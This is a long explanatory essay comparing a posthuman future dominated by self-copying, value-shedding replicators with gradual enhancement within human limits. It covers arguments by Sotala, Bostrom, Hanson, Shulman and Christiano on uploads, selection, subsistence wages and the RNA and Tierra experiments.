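# Whether a posthuman future of optimised replicators would be worse than gradual change within human limits

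## What are the two futures, and where does the comparison come from?

Technology may one day let people copy, merge and edit minds, and remove parts of them. Writers on the long-term future have described two possible outcomes. In one, beings with these powers compete for space and resources, those that multiply fastest crowd out the rest, and the survivors have lost friendship, art, curiosity and possibly consciousness. In the other, people change gradually, through brain implants or by moving their minds onto computers, and their lives remain recognisable to someone living now. Whether the first future would be worse, and why, is an ethical question, though biology and economics bear on how likely each future is.

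The comparison took this form in 2012, in a short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and the future of technology. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala had argued that various constraints keep humans in "a narrow region in a multidimensional space of possibilities". These constraints are facts about bodies, minds or surroundings that limit what people can become. For example, each person has one mind, separate from all others, and cannot copy it. Sotala held that if enough constraints were removed, competition would in time produce beings that nobody would call human. One commenter asked what was wrong with "gradually becoming an Egan's jewelhead", or with growing a prosthetic neocortex, an artificial substitute for the brain's outer layer. Sotala answered that neither outcome would be particularly bad, since both kept most constraints in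 place, but that a humanity reduced to replicators that cared only about copying themselves, and might not even be conscious, sounded much worse.

Both of the commenter's examples come from fiction. The artificial neocortex alludes to a parable about a magic earring in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012), which the blogger Scott Alexander had published shortly before. The earring whispers advice that is always better than anything the wearer would have thought of. It starts with major decisions, then advises on breakfast, and eventually dictates single muscle movements. Its wearers grow rich and beloved, and the histories of 274 of them record no regrets about following its advice. But its first advice is always to take it off, and the priests who prepare dead wearers for burial find that the neocortex has wasted away. The jewel comes from stories by Greg Egan, which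 a reader summarised beneath the parable. Everyone receives an implanted jewel at eighteen, and it learns to predict the brain's responses. Once its predictions are indistinguishable from perfect, a surgeon can remove the brain.

Sotala's answer treated the earring as harmless enough, but Scott, who invented it, disagreed. When one reader argued that a successful life was worth having no matter who was living it, Scott asked whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate the brain, absorbed its owner's goals and then lived much the same life, only better. A later essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, defends the opposite reading, that the wearer's mind may have moved into the device instead of dying. So the milder future also has critics, who object to it for reasons unrelated to replicators.

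### Sotala's argument

The case for expecting the darker future starts from natural selection. Suppose some things make copies of themselves, the copies differ slightly, later copies inherit these differences, and some differences lead to more copies than others. After enough rounds, the versions that copy best make up most of the population. Nobody has to intend this, and the result need not be pleasant or admirable. The process doesn't require genes either. Anything that makes copies of itself is a replicator, so a self-copying computer program or a copyable mind would count, just as a bacterium does. A pure replicator is one that has kept only what helps it multiply.

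Selection also removes traits that are no longer useful. Eyes take energy to grow and are useless in a lightless cave, so fish that put less energy into them do better, and the lineage eventually goes blind. Sotala's other example is the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria but two copies cause a serious disease, so the gene is a tolerable trade-off where malaria is common and only harmful elsewhere. Both traits were beneficial only because of some regular feature of the environment.

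Sotala applied the same reasoning to people. Human beings everywhere tell stories, joke, mourn, cook, marry and feel empathy, and Sotala argued that they do so because these dispositions suited creatures living under particular constraints. As technology removes those constraints one by one, people who drop a disposition that no longer helps them gain an advantage over those who keep it. This puts pressure even on people who would rather not change: "If you don't do it, then someone else will." Sotala's model for the end state was a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, in which viral RNA that only had to replicate lost most of its length. On this view, the outcome might still be recognisable as something once human if one constraint were removed, but not if enough of them were.

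The doubtful step is the inference that a valued trait becomes a disadvantage once a constraint is gone. An eye is useless in the dark, but it is much less clear that friendship or curiosity would be useless to minds that can copy themselves, and no fact about fish can settle that. Fish also cannot see what is happening to them and agree to stop it. Sotala considered a remedy of that kind, a "singleton", meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, but expected it to fail. The essay still describes the dominance of alien minds or replicators as seemingly "inevitable", though its examples support only the much weaker claim that it is a real possibility, with a mechanism that would not need anyone's consent.

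### Implants, uploads and posthumans

The hope for gradual change within human limits is older than the fear of optimised replicators. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that after Darwin's *Origin of Species* it became plausible to see present-day humanity as an early phase of evolution rather than its endpoint. By 1929 J. D. Bernal was speculating about bionic implants. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism", explained it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", a phrase that fits gradual change within human limits well.

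Transhumanism today is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits. Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, reserves "posthuman" for beings with vastly greater capacities than any present human has, and "transhuman" for the moderately enhanced people in between. Neither word implies a good life. "Posthuman" also differs in meaning from "replicator", since a posthuman might care about many things besides copying, and a pure replicator might be a rather simple object.

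Bostrom also drew a picture much like Sotala's. The ways of living open to humans form a tiny region inside a larger one open to transhumans, which lies inside a still larger one open to posthumans. Bostrom found this picture encouraging, reasoning that some of the unexplored space probably holds extremely valuable ways of living, thinking and relating to others. Sotala found it alarming. Their views are compatible, because Bostrom's claim is about what the space contains and Sotala's is about where in it competition would leave everybody. Even if the space contains many good lives, selection could drive everybody away from them. Bostrom lists the gradual erosion of things like meaningful relationships among the dangers, and recommends exploring carefully and in small steps.

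Three technologies could carry people out of the human region. A neural prosthesis is a device that replaces or supplements part of the nervous system. The New York Review of Books describes early examples such as BrainGate, an interface that let a paralysed woman move a cursor by thinking, and an implant that does the job of a damaged hippocampus in rats. Self-modification means editing one's own mind directly, for instance by resetting how cheerful one normally feels. Uploading means running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a copy an "em", short for emulation.

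The word "working" matters. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation need only give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may catch the writer's style perfectly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. By this test the commenter was too quick to treat Egan's jewel as equivalent to an upload. The jewel learns to match the brain's responses without inspecting the brain's workings, so nothing guarantees that the same processes occur in it. Anyone who thinks that consciousness or personal survival depends on those processes has a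 reason to fear the jewel that does not apply to an upload.

Uploading a person remains far off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped finely enough to show individual synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. No one had recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell. But costs are falling quickly. Tracing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the first map of a worm's nervous system and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project to model the human brain from data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

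### Fast or slow, limited or unlimited, chosen or unchosen

The commenter asked about changing "gradually", but Sotala answered in terms of constraints. Speed and constraints are separate questions, and a third, whether anyone chose the change, bears on both. People who picture the two futures tend to combine all three, so that the good future is slow, keeps human limits and has everyone's agreement, while the bad one is sudden, limitless and forced. The cases below separate the three.

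| Case | Pace | Human limits | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps failing brain parts for prostheses over decades and lives on much as before | Slow | Mostly kept | Yes |
| Someone raises their usual mood a little each year until they want nothing else | Slow | Lost | Every step, though perhaps not the result |
| Over many generations, lineages that drop costly traits outbreed those that keep them, until only pure replicators remain | Slow | Lost | No |
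| Firms copy their most productive uploads by the million | Fast | Lost | By the firms |
| A government uploads its whole population in a year, one copy each, into replicas of their old towns | Fast | Mostly kept | No |

Slow change can therefore still lead to a bad outcome. Cave fish go blind over many generations with no sharp break between generations, and a lineage of minds could lose its sense of humour in the same way. Forcibly uploading a population, by contrast, would be abrupt and gravely wrong, but it would be wrong because of the coercion, since the people would afterwards live roughly as they had before.

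Choice is the least clear of the three. People can freely take every step towards a result that none of them would have chosen, as with the yearly adjustments of mood. They can also take a step because rivals will take it if they do not, and then it is unclear how much their consent counts. Sotala's darker future consists mostly of this second kind of choice.

Uploading is hard to assign to either future. Sotala's reply put it among the changes that keep most constraints in place, which may be right for a single upload leading a quiet life. But an upload is a file that can be copied, and Bostrom lists back-up copies among the attractions of being one, along with travel at the speed of light. Sotala also ranked constraints roughly by how serious their loss would be, and uploading removes the one ranked most serious, the inability to copy the best workers. If the milder future includes uploading,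 people in it will have the means to produce the darker one, and it will stay mild only while something restrains the copying.

### What is likely, what is good, and by whose standard

In a comment under the essay on Sotala's site, one reader called the argument strong but raised three objections. The first was that human development had so far run in the opposite direction. The second was that people might find what they become far better than present-day humanity, and the reader questioned why the present view should decide the matter. The third was that the essay perhaps described the human condition too favourably, since life is often hard. Someone conceded the third point in a reply.

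Each objection raises a different kind of question. Whether development will keep its direction is a question of likelihood, which evidence from biology, history and economics can help answer. How good human life is, and how good a replicator's existence would be, are questions of value, and their answers don't depend on whether replicators ever exist. Whether to go by the judgement of people alive now or of their remote descendants is a question about which standard to use. That question also came up on LessWrong, when the commenter who had started the exchange wondered how humanity would look to an alien.

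Confusing how likely a future is with how good or bad it would be produces bad arguments. Someone can hold that a world of pure replicators would be dreadful but very unlikely, or that it is nearly certain but no great loss. How bad such a world would be does not depend on its probability, and is not evidence that it will happen. People need to consider likelihood and value together only when they must decide how much to sacrifice to avoid that future.

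"Worse" can mean worse than gradual change or worse than an empty universe. Suppose someone rates an empty universe at zero, gradual change at plus 100, and the replicator future at plus 5, zero or minus 50. All three ratings make the replicator future far worse than gradual change, but only minus 50 makes it worse than an empty universe. Sotala writes that the replicators "might not even be conscious", which is compatible with all three. If they feel nothing, and if only experience matters, their world is worth the same as an empty one, and the only loss is what could have been there instead. If they are conscious and toil without pause, the total could be positive or negative, depending on how the toil feels.

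The distinction came up in the LessWrong thread, though participants only half noticed it. One worried that people closely fitted to one set of conditions would be easier to wipe out. Another replied that this was the least of the problems, because mindless replicators spread through space and safe from every danger would still be "a horrifying future for humanity". That reply compares the replicator future with what humanity might otherwise have had, and it does not imply that extinction would be preferable. If extinction counts as zero, someone who rates the replicator future below zero should prefer extinction to it. Someone who rates it at plus 5 should not, but might still accept a considerable risk of extinction for a good chance of the gradual future.

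## Why might competition remove what people value?

One objection to Sotala's essay was that human development had so far run in the opposite direction. It has a good deal of history behind it. Life began with unconscious replicators and led to animals with minds, then to language and reason, and in the last few centuries to longer lives and much higher incomes. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gives the name "Panglossian view" to the belief that this record is good evidence of more to come, whether the evolution is biological, cultural or technological. (Dr Pangloss, in Voltaire's *Candide*, teaches that all is for the best.)

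Bostrom first questions what life's past success can show. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life starts, it dies out before anyone there can wonder about its origin. Everyone who does wonder will live on one of the remaining planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so they cannot tell from their own history how often it does. This is an observation selection effect, which arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them.

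The filter covers only what observers need to exist. It undercuts the argument from the rise of intelligent life but not the one from rising incomes, because people could have existed in 1700 and asked the same questions even if incomes had never risen afterwards. Bostrom also replies that a real trend can end because the conditions that produced it may not last, and this applies to the recent record too. He does not predict that those conditions will fail, and recommends agnosticism rather than confidence.

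### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom describes two ways in which the things people care about could disappear without a catastrophe or a collapse into simplicity. In both, organisation grows more complex and more productive.

In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, neuroscientists learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them with parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the standards spread. Uploads begin to ask why they should know arithmetic when they can rent a module to do their accounts. They ask the same about language, and eventually about running their own lives, since an "executive module" could scan their goals and manage their affairs better than they can. Some uploads prefer to keep these abilities, but they compete for resources with uploads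 that outsource them, and over time they lose.

This argument depends partly on an assumption that nobody can check yet, that mental abilities work at least as well when bought separately. Bostrom concedes that a language module might work properly only with the arithmetic module tailored to it, in which case bundles about the size of a human mind would remain competitive. Economists similarly ask why companies employ staff when they could buy each task on the market. The usual answer, which Ronald Coase gave in 1937, is that using the market has its own costs. Bostrom refers to that literature but doesn't work through it.

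The scenario also requires that the new complexes have no experiences. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which are intricate and contain conscious people. Hardly anyone thinks that a corporation or state itself feels pleasure or pain, so an unconscious but very capable economy is conceivable. The comparison is weak evidence that outsourcing would produce one, because mental modules would exchange signals much faster and more fully than a company's employees do, and nobody knows whether that difference matters for consciousness.

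Bostrom's other scenario, all work and no fun, does not rely on the claim about consciousness. Workers could be fully conscious, but joking, dancing and philosophy may stop being an advantage once conditions change, as in Sotala's argument. The fittest workers might then do nothing except "high-intensity drudgery", improving the eighth decimal of some measure of output. This scenario is the more robust of the two, since it requires only that enjoyable activities take time or energy and no longer bring enough advantage to make up for this.

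### Why incomes could fall to subsistence

People already behave in ways that natural selection would not favour for long. If they wanted above all to leave many descendants, men would donate sperm and women would donate eggs. Most do neither, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires fit an older environment in which a taste for sex and an affection for children were enough to produce offspring. If technology and society stood still for long enough, selection would probably bring desires back into line with reproduction, perhaps through a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could do this sooner. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman in the research Bostrom cites.

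Biology also slows human reproduction, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. A copied upload is an adult with job skills from the start, so Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less.

The speed matters because average income rises only while output grows faster than the population. Thomas Malthus, writing around 1800, expected population to catch up with any gain and push wages back down. Wages rose over the next two centuries instead, but on Bostrom's account this was because people did not want as many children as possible and could not have had them quickly enough. Uploads would immediately remove the second obstacle. The same contrast appears in an Econlib discussion of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where the Malthusian model has failed for centuries with biological humans but would apply once people could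 copy minds like software.

Suppose that uploads double every 10 days and that the economy doubles every year. After t days,

income per head = starting income × 2^(t/365) ÷ 2^(t/10).

After 60 days the population has doubled six times, to 64 times its original size, while output has grown by about 12 per cent. Income per head has therefore fallen to about 1.8 per cent of its starting level (1.12 ÷ 64).

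The formula assumes that nothing restrains copying and that the extra workers add nothing to output. The second assumption is too harsh. If each 1 per cent rise in the number of workers adds 0.6 per cent to output, income after 60 days is still about 21 per cent of its starting level, though it drops below 5 per cent after 120 days. Faster economic growth would also slow the decline. Shulman (2010) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that, under standard economic models, an economy of emulations could double every few weeks. With a doubling time of three weeks and the original formula, income after 60 days is about 11 per cent of its starting level. Income falls in all these versions because the population grows faster than the economy.

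The decline in income also could not continue to zero. Every copy needs a computer to run on, so the population can grow no faster than factories can supply hardware, and it stops growing when a copy's earnings no longer cover its running costs. Income would settle near the cost of running a copy, which is what "subsistence" means for an upload.

Settling space would only postpone the problem. Even if people expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow as the cube of time, whereas an unrestrained population grows exponentially. If the population doubled only once a century, it would grow about 10^27-fold between the year 1,000 and the year 10,000 of the expansion, while the reachable volume would grow 1,000-fold.

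In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) explains why copying could drive wages down even if most uploads refused to copy themselves into poverty. Imagine an uploaded contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for one. A handful of people with her attitude would be enough to cause this in any profession. There would be more contract lawyers, a large fraction of them copies of her, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

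Hanson acknowledged that some factors would slow this down. New workers have to learn particular jobs, uploads may lack suitable bodies, and a profession that depends on varied ideas gains less from a thousand copies of one person. Hanson also expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so owners of other assets could do well.

### Would play and art survive as display?

Poverty alone would not end dancing or jokes. Bostrom points out that people already did such apparently useless things in the Pleistocene, when their desires suited their surroundings, so today's mismatch between the two cannot explain them. Something about these activities must have helped people survive or reproduce.

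Costly signalling is one explanation for play and art. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, so peahens that prefer large tails get fit mates. A witty speech or a lavish party may likewise be reliable evidence of a good brain, wealth or useful allies. If future agents still need to show such qualities to one another, selection might preserve play and art as signals.

Bostrom cannot rule this out but gives three reasons for doubt. First, much display in nature serves sexual selection, but uploads reproduce by copying and so need no mates. Second, there may be ways to prove one's qualities that use fewer resources. A bank considering a loan relies more on statements and certificates of ownership than on the applicant's watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off unnecessary. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl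 chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own property, and gangs compete through violence.

Inspection is the most damaging of the three, because an upload can by its nature be inspected. Sexual selection is only one source of display, and wasteful displays can exist alongside beautiful ones. But if a buyer can test a saved copy of a mind as thoroughly as they like, the copy has little reason to prove itself by writing a sonnet. Art could still survive because someone enjoys it and pays for it, but it would then be an expense, and its survival would depend on how quickly selection removes expenses.

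### Two meanings of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and do worthwhile things for their own sake "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Being outcompeted can mean that these agents lose their resources and die out, or that they survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Copying themselves slightly more slowly than other agents is enough to shrink their share.

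Suppose that uploads who keep some leisure begin as 99 per cent of the population, and that in each round of copying they make 5 per cent fewer copies than uploads who keep none. For every upload without leisure there are 99 with it at the start, and each round multiplies that ratio by 0.95. After n rounds,

ratio = 99 × 0.95^n.

The two groups are equal in size after about 90 rounds, when the ratio reaches 1 (n = ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.95). After 180 rounds, the uploads with leisure make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Different starting figures change only how long this takes.

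| Share with leisure at the start | Fewer copies per round | Rounds until half | Time with 10-day rounds | Time with 25-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 90 | 2.5 years | 2,200 years |
| 99% | 1% | 457 | 12.5 years | 11,400 years |
| 99.9999% | 5% | 269 | 7.4 years | 6,700 years |
| 99.9999% | 1% | 1,375 | 38 years | 34,400 years |

If one upload in a million keeps no leisure at the start, instead of one in a hundred, the time only triples. The length of a round matters far more, which is why copying worries people who are not much troubled by ordinary evolution.

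The calculation tracks only each group's share of the population. If uploads with leisure multiply by 1.9 in each round while the others double, both groups grow, and the share with leisure falls without anyone having to die. Once the hardware is full, though, a falling share also means fewer uploads with leisure. If the hardware has room for a million uploads, fewer than one with leisure would remain after about 360 rounds, or roughly ten years at 10 days per round.

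These figures assume that copies inherit the taste for leisure or the lack of it, that nobody moves between groups, that no law or subsidy interferes, and that the 5 per cent handicap stays the same however rare the leisure-loving group becomes. The most important assumption is that there is a handicap at all, since without one the shares would not change. That assumption may be wrong, because rested workers may do better work, and patient agents might match their rivals by saving now and enjoying themselves later.

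Bostrom doubts that a group which maintained its numbers could be secure, because stronger rivals might seize its property or persuade governments to write laws in the rivals' favour. Even with secure property, eudaemonic agents would miss out on everything that others reached first, and Bostrom regards this lost opportunity as a disaster in itself. The change could also arrive well before selection would have caused it, because communities that expect to fall behind may give up their leisure to keep up.

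### RNA molecules and computer programs

Two famous experiments show selection discarding parts that are no longer useful. One, which Sotala took as a model, was first reported in Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*. The three biologists put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, and they made 74 such transfers in all. They cut the interval in stages to five minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first supplied most of the next sample.

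Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme, but in the tube it needed neither. The RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria after the fourth transfer, and by the 74th it had lost 83 per cent of its length. The short version produced 2.6 times as much new RNA in the same time. Since each molecule was 17 per cent as long as the original, this came to about 15 times as many molecules.

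Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, report that the RNA in the first experiment shrank from 3,600 units to 550. Popular accounts often give a larger reduction. Sotala gives 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations, and *Viruses and Evolution* gives 4,217 to 218. The final lengths of 220 and 218 seem to come from later work on the same system. The number 74 refers to transfers rather than generations, and each transfer left time for several rounds of copying.

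In the 1969 experiments, Levisohn and Spiegelman made one of RNA's four building blocks scarce. After many transfers, they obtained a variant that copied itself 56 per cent faster under the shortage than an earlier fast-growing variant did. It was no shorter, and its overall composition was practically the same. They also bred a variant that resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. Selection, which had shortened the RNA when only copying speed mattered, produced other adaptations under these conditions.

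*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, by the ecologist Thomas Ray, describes a comparable experiment with software. Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The system gave each program a share of processor time, introduced occasional random errors, and deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. In runs that favoured small size, programs shrank to as few as 22 instructions. The 22-instruction version copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the original, making it 5.75 times as efficient.

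As well as shrinking, some programs became parasites. A single error could produce a program of 45 instructions that had lost its copying routine and used its neighbour's instead. These parasites spread until hosts became scarce, and then died back. Some hosts became immune, and some parasites got round the immunity. Other programs then evolved that captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. The descendants of these programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats of 27 instructions invaded by placing themselves between members.

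Parasites could also protect variety. Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host program and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes were left. When Ray repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. The rules for sharing out processor time also affected program length. When longer programs received proportionately more time, lengths stayed at eighty-odd instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

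Only the general tendency to shed parts that use resources but serve no purpose carries over to minds. Like the case of the blind cave fish, neither experiment can show which parts of a mind those would be. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied the RNA, so the RNA did not have to copy itself. Uploads would have to pay for their hardware by doing useful work, which may require language, planning and an understanding of other people. The 17 per cent remnant is therefore a poor model of a future worker, and also of Bostrom's scenarios, which assume no loss of complexity.

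Tierra is closer to them, but its variety is not very reassuring, because parasites and cheats add to the number of types without adding anything that people would obviously value. A reader commenting on Sotala's essay also remarked that Tierra's programs had nothing to do but reproduce, so there was no value to lose.

In both experiments, variation came from copying errors, which uploads could almost eliminate by checking each copy against the original. Bostrom thinks new types could still arise when minds exchanged modules, learned or enhanced themselves. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, so selection could begin with differences that already exist.

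### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, people's descendants will know, directly and in the abstract, that they value having more descendants. They could be highly intelligent, quite unlike a stripped-down molecule, but they would have no reason to keep art or friendship except where it helped them have more descendants.

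Selection produces creatures that, in the environment where they evolved, behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted descendants. Humans do this through a jumble of desires and habits that they understand poorly. The jumble works while conditions stay much the same, but when conditions vary and change, an agent that knows its goal can work out new ways to reach it. Hanson therefore expects an explicit desire for descendants to replace the jumble. In an earlier message, *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) used economic models to predict that our descendants would be very patient, wary of risk and asexual.

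Hanson thinks that the prediction holds under almost any social arrangement. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours those who please mobs. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it. It matters little whether individuals reproduce or whole communities do so as units. The only escape Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong government over the whole civilisation and would risk letting that civilisation rot. Hanson thinks these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. In a note added the same day, Hanson admits that there may be many stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising descendants might also serve other values, though such an outcome could be hard to maintain.

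The step from behaviour to motive is weak. A person who loves children for their own sake and raises many of them is as fit as someone who raises the same number in order to have descendants. Selection favours the second person only when circumstances change so that love of children no longer leads to many children. The advantage of the explicit goal therefore depends on how often such changes happen, which Hanson does not estimate. Holding a goal explicitly also has disadvantages, since people may not trust a friend whose friendship is openly a means to an end.

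Hanson later made a point close to this last one in *More On Evolved Values*, which compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to present the rest of the mind to the world. Some part of an agent might know that it wants only long-term evolutionary success, but its press secretary would do better to profess something else. Professed values make a good impression and show who an agent's allies are, and treating something as sacred can help bind a group together. Different coalitions would profess different values. Hanson concludes that evolved values may be closer to present human ones than the earlier post suggested.

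How reassuring this is depends on what one thinks of people now. Hanson believes that human consciousness already works roughly like a press secretary. If so, descendants whose minds worked the same way would not be so strange. Someone who thinks people really do love their friends will see a loss, because professed values would no longer guide what those descendants do. Hanson also notes that the more closely others can watch an agent's decisions, the less its conduct can depart from what it professes. Uploads that could inspect one another's software might therefore have to act on the values they profess or stop professing them.

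A commenter on the later post asked what such an agent would want to reproduce. A million "children" that were mindless frogs would satisfy nobody, so the agent must have some standard for what counts as its own before it can want more of it. Hanson argues that a habit lasts only if it helps to reproduce the whole package of traits that produces it. A lineage that spent its resources on frogs would therefore soon lose out to one that didn't. This limits how loose the standard can become, but it doesn't ensure that the package includes anything people now care about.

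### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman's paper considers the wish to go on living, a trait that most people would expect to survive any competition. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and argues that competition would favour such groups because of what freely deleting copies lets them do.

Human workers get tired, bored and distracted. A firm could avoid this with emulations by saving one at its most productive moment, starting a fresh copy for each short task and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times for work that takes less than about an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best as a template for the next generation and delete the rest. And it could test a saved copy's loyalty exhaustively,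 then replace each working copy before experience changed its values. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment.

Some people already have the motives this requires. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die for their country might be willing to do so repeatedly if other copies could continue the soldier's projects.

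If wages were close to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let a lineage of this kind outbid the others for computers. Laws in one country might prevent this, but countries also compete with each other. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Individuals who value their own lives would see a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism would be readier to strike because the loss would resemble ordinary deletion and replacement.

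Copying emulations is one specific way the future could become all work and no fun. An emulation copied at its peak may fully remember holidays, friends and music, and may still love them, but it would spend its whole existence on one task without any free time. The template would keep these tastes, but hardly any of the copies would have the chance to act on them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman assumes. In nature and in business, loyalty is strong within small units and weak across large ones. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one template, what each learns on the job is hard to combine, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks that contracts and property rights could secure most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation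 that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

The reply gives good reasons to doubt that superorganisms would grow to the size of a civilisation, but much weaker reasons to think that the wish to live would survive. Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for emulations that peacefully accept such terms, though probably much less than devotion to a superorganism would require. Under either arrangement, emulations that insist on living longer than they can pay for leave fewer copies.

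Shulman also suggests that superorganisms could help limit competition. Copies with stable, tested loyalties could staff joint inspection teams that rival powers would trust, making treaties enforceable. That would make a singleton easier to establish, which would lower the risk that unrestrained competition erases human values but raise the risk that a single power with bad values imposes them permanently.

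## Could agents with richer values compete with pure replicators?

Bostrom's leisure-loving uploads fall behind because they enjoy themselves while their rivals are still multiplying. They could keep their share steady by working and copying themselves as hard as their rivals for as long as that brought an advantage, and turning to music and friendship only afterwards. This would remove the 5 per cent handicap in the earlier calculation.

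The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a general argument of this kind in 2013. He expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He often heard people talk as if it were heading towards cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy unless somebody made an extraordinary effort to prevent it, and he thought they were mistaken.

### Selection for patience

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of herself. If the first started by making people happy while the second expanded unchecked, there would soon be few resources left to make anyone happy. The first person would do better to survive, gather resources and defend them, or to join with others to stop the expansion, and leave making happy people until later. The second person has reason to follow the same plan, and while the two behave alike, neither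 gains an advantage over the other.

Selection does favour agents who care about the distant future. If two funds start at the same size and both earn 5 per cent a year, but one spends enough that it grows by only 3 per cent, the thriftier fund will be about 15,000 times as large after 500 years. Christiano expected the same pattern elsewhere. People who care about later generations may have more children to influence them, and people who care what government will be like in a century will use their political influence for that instead of for victories today. After a thousand years of such selection, the most influential values would be those of people who had cared at the start about what would happen a thousand years later. Wishes that concern only one's own life would gradually lose influence.

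Hanson also predicted patient descendants who would know what they wanted, but he expected them to want more descendants. Christiano's argument implies that agents with almost any goal that is long-term enough would compete equally well, because all such goals require much the same behaviour in the meantime.

If that is right, we need to explain why evolution has so far produced creatures with such narrow concerns. Christiano's explanation is partly that animals act on hunger, fear and lust rather than working backwards from a distant outcome to what they should do today. No animal breeds because it has worked out that offspring would be useful, so only animals with a direct urge to breed leave any. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want it only as a means find it hard to pursue without compromising their values.

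The other part of the explanation is that children don't reliably inherit their parents' values. Someone with a long-term aim would like successors who share it, but children are very imperfect copies of their parents and have values of their own. A charitable foundation has the same problem, because it can grow only by hiring, and each new employee pulls it back towards the ordinary values of the available candidates. Selection cannot spread an aim that parents cannot reliably pass on, however well it would serve those who held it. Christiano thought this would change once people could directly set the values of the next generation, which machine intelligence might allow.

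Both explanations fit the past well. But the prediction depends on planners who can look centuries ahead and successors who keep their predecessors' aims, and neither exists yet. The point about organisations partly undermines the prediction, because the people who run them can plan and still slip from wanting growth as a means to wanting it as an end.

Patient agents are also not necessarily decent, since a tyrant can be patient. Christiano's optimism therefore also depended on the claim that, once short-term wishes drop out, what people want for the far future resembles their stated moral views. Christiano's impression was that most people favour reflection over fixing hasty judgements for ever, and that few want a large part of civilisation's resources for their own family or nation. Christiano admitted that this impression came mostly from academics and intellectuals. By Christiano's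 own values, a future that people with such wishes bargained over would be worse than an ideal one by perhaps a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

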